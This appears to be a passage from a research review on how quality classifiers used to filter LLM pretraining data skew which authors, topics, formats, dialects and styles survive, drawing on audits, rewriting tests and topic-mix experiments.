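They first scored 9,900 news articles from reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, using a published list of outlets rated for factual accuracy. The two distributions of scores did not differ significantly ($p=0.085$). By the usual approximation, this result at these sample sizes means that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles below any given score were within about 2 percentage points of each other. An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93. Similar scores are to be expected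 from a filter based on word counts, since false news uses much the same vocabulary as true news.

The second test used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, each graded by trained examiners. The grades correlated only weakly with the filter's scores ($r=0.12$), and the exam question mattered much more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those on whether it is best to travel in a group with a guide averaged 0.05. None of the other six questions averaged more than 0.22. Grade and question together explained 71% of the variance in the filter's scores, nearly all of it because of the question. The team suggests that the travel question led candidates to write about personal experiences.

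GPT-3's random cut-off gives an essay scoring 0.74 a 1 in 8 chance of being kept, and an essay scoring 0.05 a 1 in 400 chance. It would therefore be far more likely to keep a weak essay about advertising than an excellent one about guided tours.

Finally, the team scored Pulitzer Prize-winning books. Non-fiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored low, even compared with a collection of self-published fiction. This is surprising because some of the prize-winners came from Books3, which had also supplied positive examples for the classifier. Presumably verse and dialogue are too small a part of the reference set to offset its news and encyclopedia articles.

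These tests don't entirely rule out the innocent explanation. The correlation with essay grades is weak but positive, and the students who wrote the school articles were not exam candidates. But even if developers meant the filter only to remove junk, its cut-off also discards most readable text, and the tests show that the part it keeps is not the more accurate or better graded.

Gururangan and colleagues describe the result using the sociolinguistic term "language ideology", which means a set of beliefs about language, often unspoken, that people use to justify how a society uses it and which forms it values. The best-known example is the belief in a standard language. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes this as the idea that one variety of English is neutral, intelligible to everyone and suitable for every occasion, which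 makes all the others look deficient. The ideology behind a quality filter lies in the developers' decision to treat Wikipedia, books and news as the model of good text, and the classifier then applies that decision to billions of pages.

Gururangan and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid bias by finding a better reference set, because every choice of text rests on some view of what language is for. Pulitzer Prizes, another standard of quality, are also slanted, with 84% having gone to white authors and 84% to men as of 2016. The researchers conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, and they ask developers to state what they selected and why.

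### Websites whose owners describe themselves

*AboutMe* covers far more of the web than school newspapers, which come from one country and one narrow genre. Its dataset contains "about" pages from 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl, each paired with another random page from the same site. The researchers used the "about" page to learn about the site's owner and ran the filters on the other page, so the scores reflect the site's ordinary content rather than the owner's self-description.

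The team sorted the sites into 50 topics by the words on their "about" pages. A classifier separated individuals from organisations, and a language model picked out the roles individuals gave themselves, such as "teacher", "attorney" or "mom". The team also used place names on the "about" pages to match roughly 6.5 million sites to a country, and 91% of the matches it checked were correct.

The study is particularly useful here because four of its filters differ only in their reference set. All four are copies of the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier, with the same negative examples and about 300 million words of positive ones. The team looked at which sites fell in the top and bottom tenths of each classifier's scores. With no skew, every topic and occupation would have 10% of its pages in each tenth. The table gives some of the groups furthest from 10%.

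| Reference set | Topics most often in the top tenth | Occupations most often in the top tenth | Occupations most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mix of Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books | News 27%, film 24% | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | Home inspector 33%, estate agent 24% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | News 32%, software 20% | Game developer 43%, game designer 39% | Home inspector 31%, estate agent 26% |
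| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News 28%, clubs 23% | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
| Wikipedia | Research 26%, film 25% | Prize laureate 35%, soprano 33% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |

The classifiers differed only in their reference set, so the reference set must account for the differences in which sources they scored highly. With the Reddit set, the classifier gave high scores to people who make games and software, which fits the interests of a site whose users are mostly young and male. With Wikipedia, it gave high scores to musicians and academics, who have many biographies there. News did best with the three sets that include pages people had linked to or cited, and less well with Wikipedia alone (17%).

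The lowest-scoring groups varied less across reference sets than the highest-scoring ones. Pages by home inspectors, and pages about homes more broadly, scored poorly with all four sets. This may be because the classifiers share their negative examples and none of the reference sets is likely to contain much marketing for local services. With the Wikipedia set, people who called themselves "momma", "mommy" or "mama" also scored poorly, with 19 or 20% of pages for each of the terms in the bottom tenth.

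The direction of a skew can depend on how strict the filter is. Personal blogs made up 1.7% of the sites. With the Reddit set, keeping only the top tenth would raise their share to 3.2%, while removing only the bottom tenth would lower it slightly, to 1.6%. Blogs are unusually common at both ends of the score range, so an audit at one keep rate can give the wrong answer for another.

A filter's scores depend on its method as well as its reference set. The team also scored pages with CCNet's Wikipedia-based perplexity filter, whose average scores by topic correlated at only 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier. Law firms and religious sites scored well on the perplexity filter, though neither was among the classifier's four highest-scoring topics.

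### Prestige, organisations and countries

The occupations in the table suggest a bias towards high-status work. *AboutMe* tested this by comparing the average scores of 462 occupations with survey ratings of their prestige. More prestigious occupations tended to score higher with all four reference sets, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for 3 to 5% of the variation in average scores between occupations. The correlations with salary were weaker, at 0.11 to 0.13, and were not significant after correction for multiple tests. This may be because occupations such as soprano and historian score high when people write about them, rather than because they pay well. The prestige ratings and salaries are from the US, but many of the websites are not.

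With GPT-3's mix as the reference set, 15% of individuals' pages scored in the top tenth, compared with 8% of organisations' pages. The team had expected organisations to score higher because they can afford editors. The gap was smaller with the other sets, and smallest with pages cited by Wikipedia (11% against 10%). Topic explains part of the gap, since organisations run most of the sites that sell products. But with GPT-3's mix, individuals also scored significantly higher within 92% of the topics.

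This result is compatible with the school newspaper finding, where "I" and "you" lowered the score, because the comparisons are different. The school study compared opinion pieces with one another, all of them continuous prose. Organisations' web pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive than individuals' pages, with more numbers and symbols in place of words. A personal essay can therefore lose points for its pronouns and still score well above a product catalogue. The result is evidence against any simple claim that these filters score institutions above ordinary people.

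None of the four classifiers' average scores correlated significantly with a country's gross domestic product either. The perplexity filter's scores did, weakly, but the correlation disappeared when the team left out China. The test used total output, which measures the size of an economy and not how rich its people are, so India ranks far above Switzerland. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the filters favour wealthy populations, and none about differences within a country, which the school study measured.

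In a final regression on topic, region, type of owner and page length, topic had the largest effects. With GPT-3's mix, news sites scored almost one standard deviation higher than cleaning and repair services when the other features were equal. Continents differed by at most 0.09 standard deviations. Sites from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand scored slightly lower than others in the same region and on the same topic, despite the British and American slant of the reference sets. But together these features explained only 12% of the variance in scores with GPT-3's mix, and less than 4% with Wikipedia alone.

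This gives some support to the suspicion that subject matter explains much of the gap between rural and urban schools. The gap could still be harmful. Controlling for topic helps explain how a skew arises, but the filter doesn't control for topic when it selects pages. If home inspectors mostly write about houses and the filter removes pages about houses, the model will train on less of what home inspectors write. How much this matters depends on how many of the removed pages were worth keeping, which neither study measured.

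### Newer classifiers

Both studies audited filters from 2020 to 2023. Few audits have examined whose writing the classifiers behind DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC keep, and the results for older filters may not carry over to them. For instance, DCLM's reference set consists largely of answers addressed to a reader, so its classifier may not penalise the word "you" at all. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested the FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron classifiers in 2026, but they compared texts by style and subject, not by author.

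*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an audit by social group. It covers African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use. The variety has its own grammar, which allows sentences such as "he be driving" for a habitual action and "he at home" without "is". The team ran 16 automatic filters, including those of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on web pages from RedPajama's second, lightly filtered corpus. An existing classifier had labelled 235,490 of the pages as very probably African American Language, and the team drew an equal number labelled as very probably White Mainstream English, the variety common in schools and newspapers.

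Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia text in their reference sets, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written in mainstream English. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers did not use Wikipedia as a reference, so at most one of them can be the third exception, and at least one must be among the thirteen.

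The labels are the weak point. The classifier that assigned them was trained on tweets, and Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to check its labels on another web corpus, C4. Among pages with a probability of at least 0.8, the threshold for the filter test, the speakers found features of the variety in only about 30%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. If the pages in the filter test were similar, much of what the filters scored low was spam that deserved a low score. The pages labeled African American were also about a third shorter on average, and shorter texts score lower, at least in the older filters.

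The same problem makes the study's most striking result hard to interpret. The classifier labelled 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb as African American Language, and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. The labelled documents therefore survived at about a thirtieth of the average rate. But spam and song lyrics would fail a test of educational value whatever their dialect, and at least 12% of the labelled documents in C4 shared text with hip-hop songs. The drop is real, but it is unclear how much of it is due to dialect.

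Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on transcripts of conversations between African American speakers, a more reliable sample of the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters scored these transcripts above both song lyrics and tweets, which suggests that the filters respond to genre as well as dialect. The test had no matching transcripts of white speakers, so it can't show whether the filters would score similar conversations in different dialects alike.

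In another audit, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) looked at the people a text mentions instead of its author. They built two classifiers in the style of GPT-3's, one with Wikipedia as its reference set and one with OpenWebText. They applied both to web pages from 2024 that named people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they were of Western or post-colonial origin, with the post-colonial group including minorities such as African Americans.

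Both filters removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women, even though men dominate both reference sets. The OpenWebText filter removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of the mentions of Western women, and the gap among people of post-colonial origin was nearly as large. The Wikipedia filter removed fewer mentions overall. Origin made little difference with either filter. The study doesn't explain the result, but page topic is an obvious possible explanation, since men and women with Wikidata entries may appear on different kinds of page. Whatever the cause, an imbalance among a reference set's authors or subjects doesn't automatically reappear in what the filter keeps.

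Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that these filters were poor at removing harmful text. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences, but 69% of those that blocklists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The quality score does not track safety, just as it does not track factual accuracy or examiners' grades.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits filters by gender and world region, but it covers filters that remove harmful content rather than quality classifiers. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) measures how common American English is in training data, but this measure can't separate the effect of a filter from the make-up of the crawl. The two older studies are still the main evidence on authors' country, occupation or social class. Researchers could extend them without collecting new data, because the *AboutMe*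 dataset and the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers are all public.

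## Tests that change a document's style and keep its content

Authors differ in both how they write and what they write about, so the two are hard to separate in an audit. A rewriting test separates them by scoring the same page before and after someone rewords it without changing the facts. Any change in the score must then come from the presentation.

These tests work only if the rewriting preserves the content. Rewriting thousands of pages by hand would cost too much, so researchers use a language model, which may drop facts, add new ones, or introduce patterns typical of its own output.

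### Web pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran such a test on the classifiers used to build FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. They had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, even the unimportant ones, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. Three classifiers then scored both versions of each page.

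| Classifier | Mean score, original pages | Mean score, rewritten pages | Pages that passed the threshold of 3 only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Nemotron-4's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

All three averages rose, by 0.30 to 0.43 points on a scale of 0 to 5. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent classifiers would be, because the three share an embedding model and the two Nemotron classifiers were trained on FineWeb-Edu's sample of pages.

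The last column matters more than the averages, because a page enters FineWeb-Edu only if its rounded score is at least 3. The paper's abstract says that FineWeb-Edu's classifier would reverse its decision on about 7% of pages, but the body gives 6% for that classifier and over 7% for the Mixtral one. The published version of July 2026 still has both figures, so the safest reading is 5 to 7% across the three classifiers.

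FineWeb-Edu's classifier normally passes less than a tenth of FineWeb, so another 6% would increase the number of accepted pages by more than half. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't report how many pages fell below the threshold after rewriting, so the net increase may be smaller. At a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still passed about 1% of the rewritten pages, the worst result of the three, even though it had the smallest average rise.

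Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz print three examples with their scores. One is a customer's review of a chocolate-flavoured tea. Qwen added a heading, changed "I" to "a user", and left the substance largely unchanged. The score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, high enough for the corpus to include the review. A blog post inviting readers to answer a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, even though the haiku itself gained only a comma or two. (Scores can fall slightly below zero because the classifier is a linear regression.) The third page advertises a classroom activity on binary code. It already read like a school resource, and its score barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

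The effect appears across many kinds of page, though the tea and the haiku are extreme cases. The team drew 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject domains and repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Rewriting raised the average score in every domain, including science, which started among the highest. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median original page.

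### What else the rewriting changed

The test shows that presentation affects the score, but it is weaker evidence that the classifiers favour Wikipedia's style in particular, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tried only one style. The scores might also have risen if Qwen had turned the pages into friendly blog posts or just corrected their grammar.

*Under the Surface* (2024) compared human social media posts with machine-written counterparts, examining 110 posts closely. The machine versions tended to be longer and more descriptive. They completed sentences that people had left as fragments, and they followed standard grammar and punctuation where people had broken the rules on purpose to set a tone. A page that Qwen has rewritten as an encyclopedia article may therefore differ from the original because of Qwen's own style as well as the requested one. A second rewrite by Qwen, in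 a style far from Wikipedia's, would help separate the two effects.

Qwen's versions also differ from the originals in both wording and layout, and their section headings and tidy paragraphs might raise the score by themselves. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, separated wording from layout in a related experiment. They trained a small language model to tell whether a text came from C4 or FineWeb, two corpora made from the same crawl by similar rules. The model was right 87% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine learning researchers and 50% for guessing.

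They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite both corpora and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell only to 83% when GPT-4o-mini was told to rewrite sentence by sentence and keep the format. It fell to 80% with a freer prompt, and to 66% when the prompt also discouraged line breaks and lists. Stripping the layout from the original texts without rewording them gave 72%. So the two corpora differ more in layout than in phrasing, though some difference remains after both changes.

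Those figures concern the origin of a text, and a quality classifier may respond to other features. But the experiment shows how much information layout can carry, and nobody seems to have repeated it with quality scores. It also shows how easily rewriting a text's style can change other traits. The last prompt shortened FineWeb's texts more than C4's, cutting the average gap in length from 196 tokens to 118, so part of the fall to 66% may be due to length.

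Another factor is that the embedding model behind all three educational classifiers processes at most 512 tokens. FineWeb's texts averaged 621 tokens in Mansour and Heckel's sample, so the classifiers often score only the first part of a text. If Qwen moved the most informative material to the top, as encyclopedia articles do, that part would have better content even though the page as a whole contained the same facts.

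### Whether the higher score is deserved

Rewriting may also make a page better. Reorganising a rambling page makes it easier to follow, and FineWeb-Edu's grading criteria reward coherent, well-organised writing. A classifier that gave the clearer page a higher score would be working as its developers intended.

But the criteria can't justify the whole rise. A grade of 3 also requires concepts from a school curriculum, and rewriting a tea review in the third person doesn't add any. If Qwen followed its instructions, it added no new concepts to any page, so the pages that crossed the threshold should mostly be ones where bad writing had hidden the concepts. The paper doesn't report how many of those pages were like this.

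Another approach is to ask whether rewritten pages are better training data, regardless of how they score on the quality criteria. Many developers think they are. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that Nemotron-CC used Wikipedia-style rewriting to improve low-quality pages. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens of rewritten web text to compare prompts, models and source pages. Pages rewritten as tables, maths problems, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials made better training data than carefully filtered web pages. The choice of format made a large difference, but using a rewriting model with more than a billion parameters brought no further benefit.

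*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which draws on more than 1,000 trained models, found that models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. Models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. If rephrasing improved each page on its own, training only on rephrased pages should have worked best. The benefit instead seems to come from the mixture, which a classifier cannot measure by scoring one page at a time.

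An encyclopedic style may not be the best one for training either. Datology AI, a company that curates training data, reports that including more natural conversation improved its models, although the gains were modest and shrank as the share of conversation grew. *Synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, an online summary of the work by Niklaus and colleagues, reports that some of the formats that trained the best models received lower quality scores after rewriting, and that the educational score could be misleading. This account is second-hand, but it fits the other results. Part of the rise in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test is probably justified, but the score doesn't reliably show which part.

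### Checking the annotator's grades

A preference for encyclopedic prose could have come from FineWeb-Edu's classifier or from the Llama model that graded the classifier's training pages. To find out which, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students on a language-processing course grade 100 documents using the original criteria, with three students per document. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and the researchers concluded that much of the problem comes from the LLM's grades.

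The choice of documents limits this conclusion. The researchers started with those whose classifier score changed most between the original and the rewritten version, so the sample consists of the pages on which style mattered most. Llama may be much closer to human graders on ordinary pages.

They then balanced the sample so that each of Llama's grades was equally common, which alone would produce some of the gap. Suppose Llama's grades were right on average but noisy. Far more web pages deserve a 3 than a 5, so a page that Llama graded 4 would more often be an overrated 3 than an underrated 5, and careful human graders would tend to grade it lower. The opposite happens at the bottom of the scale, but high grades make up a much larger share of a balanced sample than of the web.

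A gap of 0.77 points, even if real, would not by itself be a bias towards any style. If Llama overrated every page by the same amount, developers could raise the threshold and get the same corpus. The direct way to test whether Llama overrates encyclopedic prose more than other prose would be to have it grade each page before and after rewriting. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report no such comparison. They also don't say which version the students read or how closely the students agreed with one another.

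The human check is therefore suggestive at most. The better argument that the skew starts with the annotator is that the classifier learns what counts as educational only from Llama's grades. Those grades depend on the criteria in the prompt and on whatever Llama associates with textbooks and tutorials. These associations work as an implicit reference set that nobody chose document by document and nobody can inspect.

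An implicit reference set can also spread from one project to another. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 texts to choose the LLM and prompt that would grade Romanian pages. People graded 50 of them, and the other 50 were translated FineWeb-Edu pages that kept their scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The LLM and prompt were therefore chosen partly by how well they matched that classifier's scores.

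### Exam questions among web pages

If the grading criteria act as a reference set, different criteria should favour different text. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models. They mixed 35 exam questions into 99,965 FineWeb pages and looked at where each of four classifiers ranked the questions. Fifteen came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), ten from GSM8K (school maths problems) and ten from GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Each question was a separate document that included any answer choices and the solution.

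DCLM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of all documents. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions high, though less consistently. The team's own classifier did not rank them noticeably higher than other documents.

The most obvious explanation for the difference between FineWeb-Edu's classifier and Gaperon's is the prompt used to grade their training pages. Both classifiers were trained on grades from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Godey and colleagues asked for grades based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, while the FineWeb-Edu prompt was about value for teaching and listed exercises with solutions as a mark of a good page. The classifiers also use different underlying models and were trained on different pages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

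Godey and colleagues point to the reference set used to train DCLM's classifier, which consists of chatbot answers and posts from Explain Like I'm Five. These texts tend to pair a short question with a direct answer and brief reasoning, as do exam questions with worked solutions.

Unlike a rewriting test, this experiment does not hold content fixed, because exam questions differ from web pages in subject as well as form. The sample of 35 questions is also small. A stronger version would rewrite the same questions as continuous prose and score them again.

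The preference matters because copies of benchmark questions leak onto the web. If a filter keeps 5% of all pages and every leaked question, those questions become 20 times as common in the filtered corpus as they were in the pool. At DCLM's actual keep rate of 10%, they would be 10 times as common. A model trained on the filtered corpus may then score well on the benchmark because it has already seen the questions.

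Godey and colleagues found some sign of this in OLMo, a series of open models. They found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, which includes web text filtered by DCLM's classifier, but only 1% in the training data of OLMo 1. The two training sets also differ in other ways, and some matches are stock phrases that aren't evidence of a leak. All ten models they tested did better on the matched questions than on the others, by 4 to 9 points overall. Leaked copies may have helped the models, or those questions may just be easier.

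### Machine-written text

For a long time, machine-sounding text counted as a sign of a bad page. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) reported that software trained to detect machine-written text was good at finding bad web pages, and better than a baseline spam classifier. Machine translations, essay mills and pages stuffed with search terms were among the worst pages.

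Some newer filters are trained mostly on machine-written positive examples. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a pre-training corpus, trained one of its classifiers on 200,000 positive examples, of which 190,000 were machine-written documents and 10,000 were web pages that an LLM had graded highly. Anything that distinguishes a chatbot's prose from ordinary web pages can raise a document's score under such a filter, as it can under DCLM's.

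FineWeb-Edu's classifier had no such examples, since it was trained only on web pages. Yet *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that a FineWeb-Edu classifier scored some machine-generated text above genuine web pages, perhaps because most of that text is technical documentation. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifier prefers machine prose, since it may be responding to the type of document. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test provides better evidence because it keeps the content nearly fixed, but it can't separate the effect of Qwen's style from that of Wikipedia's. A controlled test would need people and a model to write up the same facts in the same style.

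A quality score that depends on presentation is also a security weakness, because people who want to influence a model could restyle unsuitable text so that it scores well.

### Length as a shortcut

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a good reason to hold length nearly constant, since a classifier can tell texts apart by length alone. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), the published version of *The Data-Quality Illusion*, describes a classifier that gave higher scores to shorter texts. Its reference set was OpenOrca's chatbot answers, and its negative examples were RedPajama's web pages. OpenOrca's texts are shorter, so length was an easy way to distinguish the two.

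The density ratio shows why. If $\ell$ is the length of document $x$, the ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{pool}}(\ell)}\times\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid\ell)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x\mid\ell)}.$$

The first factor depends only on length. If 60% of the reference texts are under 200 words, compared with 20% of the pool, a text under 200 words gets a factor of 3 in its favour on average, regardless of its content.

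Nait Saada and colleagues first tried to correct the preference for short texts by retraining the classifier with only OpenOrca texts above a minimum length of 500 or 700 as positive examples. (One of their figure captions says they removed the long texts instead, but the main text and another caption describe a minimum.) The preference remained, presumably because the two sets still had different length distributions. It disappeared only when they selected negative examples whose lengths matched those of the shorter reference texts. Matching brings the first factor close to 1, so length no longer helps the classifier and it must use other features.

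Whether such a shortcut favours short or long texts depends on both the reference set and the negative examples. The classifier showed no preference for short texts when the reference set was KnowledgePile instead, and the rebuilt GPT-3 filter favoured long school articles. A developer who changes only the reference set may therefore introduce a new shortcut without noticing.

The same correction would work for other measurable traits, such as the number of headings or the share of first-person sentences, but developers have to know which traits to match. Nait Saada and colleagues say that unwanted features are hard to identify, and length is the one they identified. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to look for others. The model's developers test their quality classifiers on a small set of web pages picked by hand to expose particular failures. Some of the pages are well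 written but cover taboo subjects, so a classifier might score them low because of their topic.

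## Measurements of topic, format, variety and viewpoint in filtered corpora

Audits and rewriting tests measure how a filter scores individual pages. A preference found this way may change a corpus a lot or hardly at all, depending on how many pages score near the threshold. To measure the change, researchers have to label a whole corpus and compare the share of each kind of page before and after filtering.

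Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured the topics and formats of the pages selected by the filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Their WebOrganizer system labels each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A recipe, for example, has the topic "Food & Dining" and the format "Tutorial". The team drafted the categories from existing web directories and had Llama 3.1 405B sort sample pages into them. They revised categories that Llama mixed up, for example by merging comment sections with discussion forums. They then trained two small classifiers to reproduce Llama's labels and ran them over 200 billion tokens of web text.

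On pages where Llama was at least 75% confident, the small classifiers agreed with it on topic 93.5% of the time and on format 91.8% of the time. They probably did worse on the remaining pages, which made up 14% of the total for topic and 21% for format. Errors of this size could account for a 10% relative change in a topic's share, but they matter little when the share quadruples.

The 200-billion-token pool is what remained of a 1.6-trillion-token crawl after rule-based filtering and deduplication, so "before" means after this cleaning but before the classifier. For each filter, Wettig and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the pool. The two filters therefore differed only in their classifiers. The published corpora used stricter cut-offs (10% for DCLM and less for FineWeb-Edu), so their skew may be larger.

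### What the two filters keep

The tables give the categories that changed most, as percentages of the text.

| Topic | Pool | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| History | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Literature | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
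| Software Development | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Travel | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Fashion & Beauty | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

| Format | Pool | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Non-fiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
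| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Audio transcript | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Q&A forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Content listing | 7.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

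FineWeb-Edu's filter quadrupled the share of history text. Since the filter kept 15% of the pool overall, it kept about 60% of the history text, compared with 3% of the entertainment text. The topics and formats that gained most match the grading criteria, which reward school subjects and textbook-like explanation. "Knowledge article", the format that gained most, covers neutral, objective writing of the kind found on Wikipedia. Surprisingly, the share of academic writing rose 3.6-fold, although Penedo and colleagues had designed the prompt not to favour technical pages.

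DCLM's filter moved several categories the opposite way. Games, comment sections and creative writing gained, while Education & Jobs lost more than a third of its share. Question-and-answer forums had the biggest relative gain, rising to 3.2 times their share of the pool, and pages of frequently asked questions rose to 2.4 times theirs. Both resemble the filter's reference set of chatbot answers and Explain Like I'm Five posts. The gains for games and software also match the results in *AboutMe*, where the classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit gave game and software developers some of its highest scores. The gain for creative writing is harder to explain from the published recipe, though people often ask chatbots for stories.

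Both filters cut product pages, travel, sport, fashion and home improvement. Some of what they cut was noise. Pages that WebOrganizer labels as spam or advertising fell from 2.2% of the text to 0.5% with FineWeb-Edu's filter and 1.4% with DCLM's, and product pages probably contain more junk than encyclopedia articles. But the filters must also have removed many readable pages, because few people would say that 97% of writing about entertainment is noise.

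The gains across topics add up to roughly 36% of the text for FineWeb-Edu's filter and 20% for DCLM's. For formats, the rough totals are closer, at 31% and 28%. Penedo and colleagues found a similar topic skew by another method. They took 50,000 pages each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, and had Llama name the groups. Education, history and culture gained share, while business, entertainment, travel and real estate lost it.

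### How much of the benchmark gain comes from the mix

A filter can raise benchmark scores by picking better pages within each category, or by shifting the mix towards categories that suit the benchmark. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues matched the share of each topic, each format, or each combination of the two in each filter's output, then drew pages at random within each category. They trained a model of about 1.4 billion parameters on each selection and averaged its accuracy over nine benchmarks.

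| Training text | Average for FineWeb-Edu | Share of gain | Average for DCLM | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 51.6 | | 51.6 | |
| Random pages in the filter's topic mix | 52.4 | 29% | 51.8 | 9% |
| Random pages in the filter's format mix | 52.5 | 33% | 52.0 | 16% |
| Random pages in both mixes combined | 53.8 | 84% | 52.8 | 35% |
| Pages the filter chose | 54.2 | 100% | 55.1 | 100% |

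These percentages are rough because the total gain is only 2.6 points for one filter and 3.5 for the other, but the gap between 84% for FineWeb-Edu and 35% for DCLM is still wide. Most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from the kinds of page it keeps, and a developer could have obtained that much by randomly sampling more science and history pages. DCLM's advantage depends more on which pages the classifier picks within each kind. The two filters were closer on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, where the mix explained 73% of the gain for FineWeb-Edu and 56% for DCLM.

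These figures divide up only the benchmark gain, not the filter's total effect on the text. Wettig and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity on text held out from the pool. It rose from 12.1 with random pages to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's filter, but only to 12.9 with random pages matched to the filter's mix of topics and formats. The mix therefore explains 84% of the benchmark gain but less than a third of the rise in perplexity. For DCLM the corresponding perplexities are 14.0 and 12.5, so the mix leaves about four fifths of the rise unexplained. The remainder must come from differences among pages of the same topic and format, such as style, length and the amount of junk. Part of this remainder is harmless, since a model trained on cleaner text should assign spam a lower probability.

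Penedo and colleagues measured this kind of loss for each source by comparing the perplexity of models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu.

| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on history by period | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Wikipedia, general sample | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Wikipedia on sport and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
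| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets labelled white | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets labelled African American | 246.9 | 575.1 |

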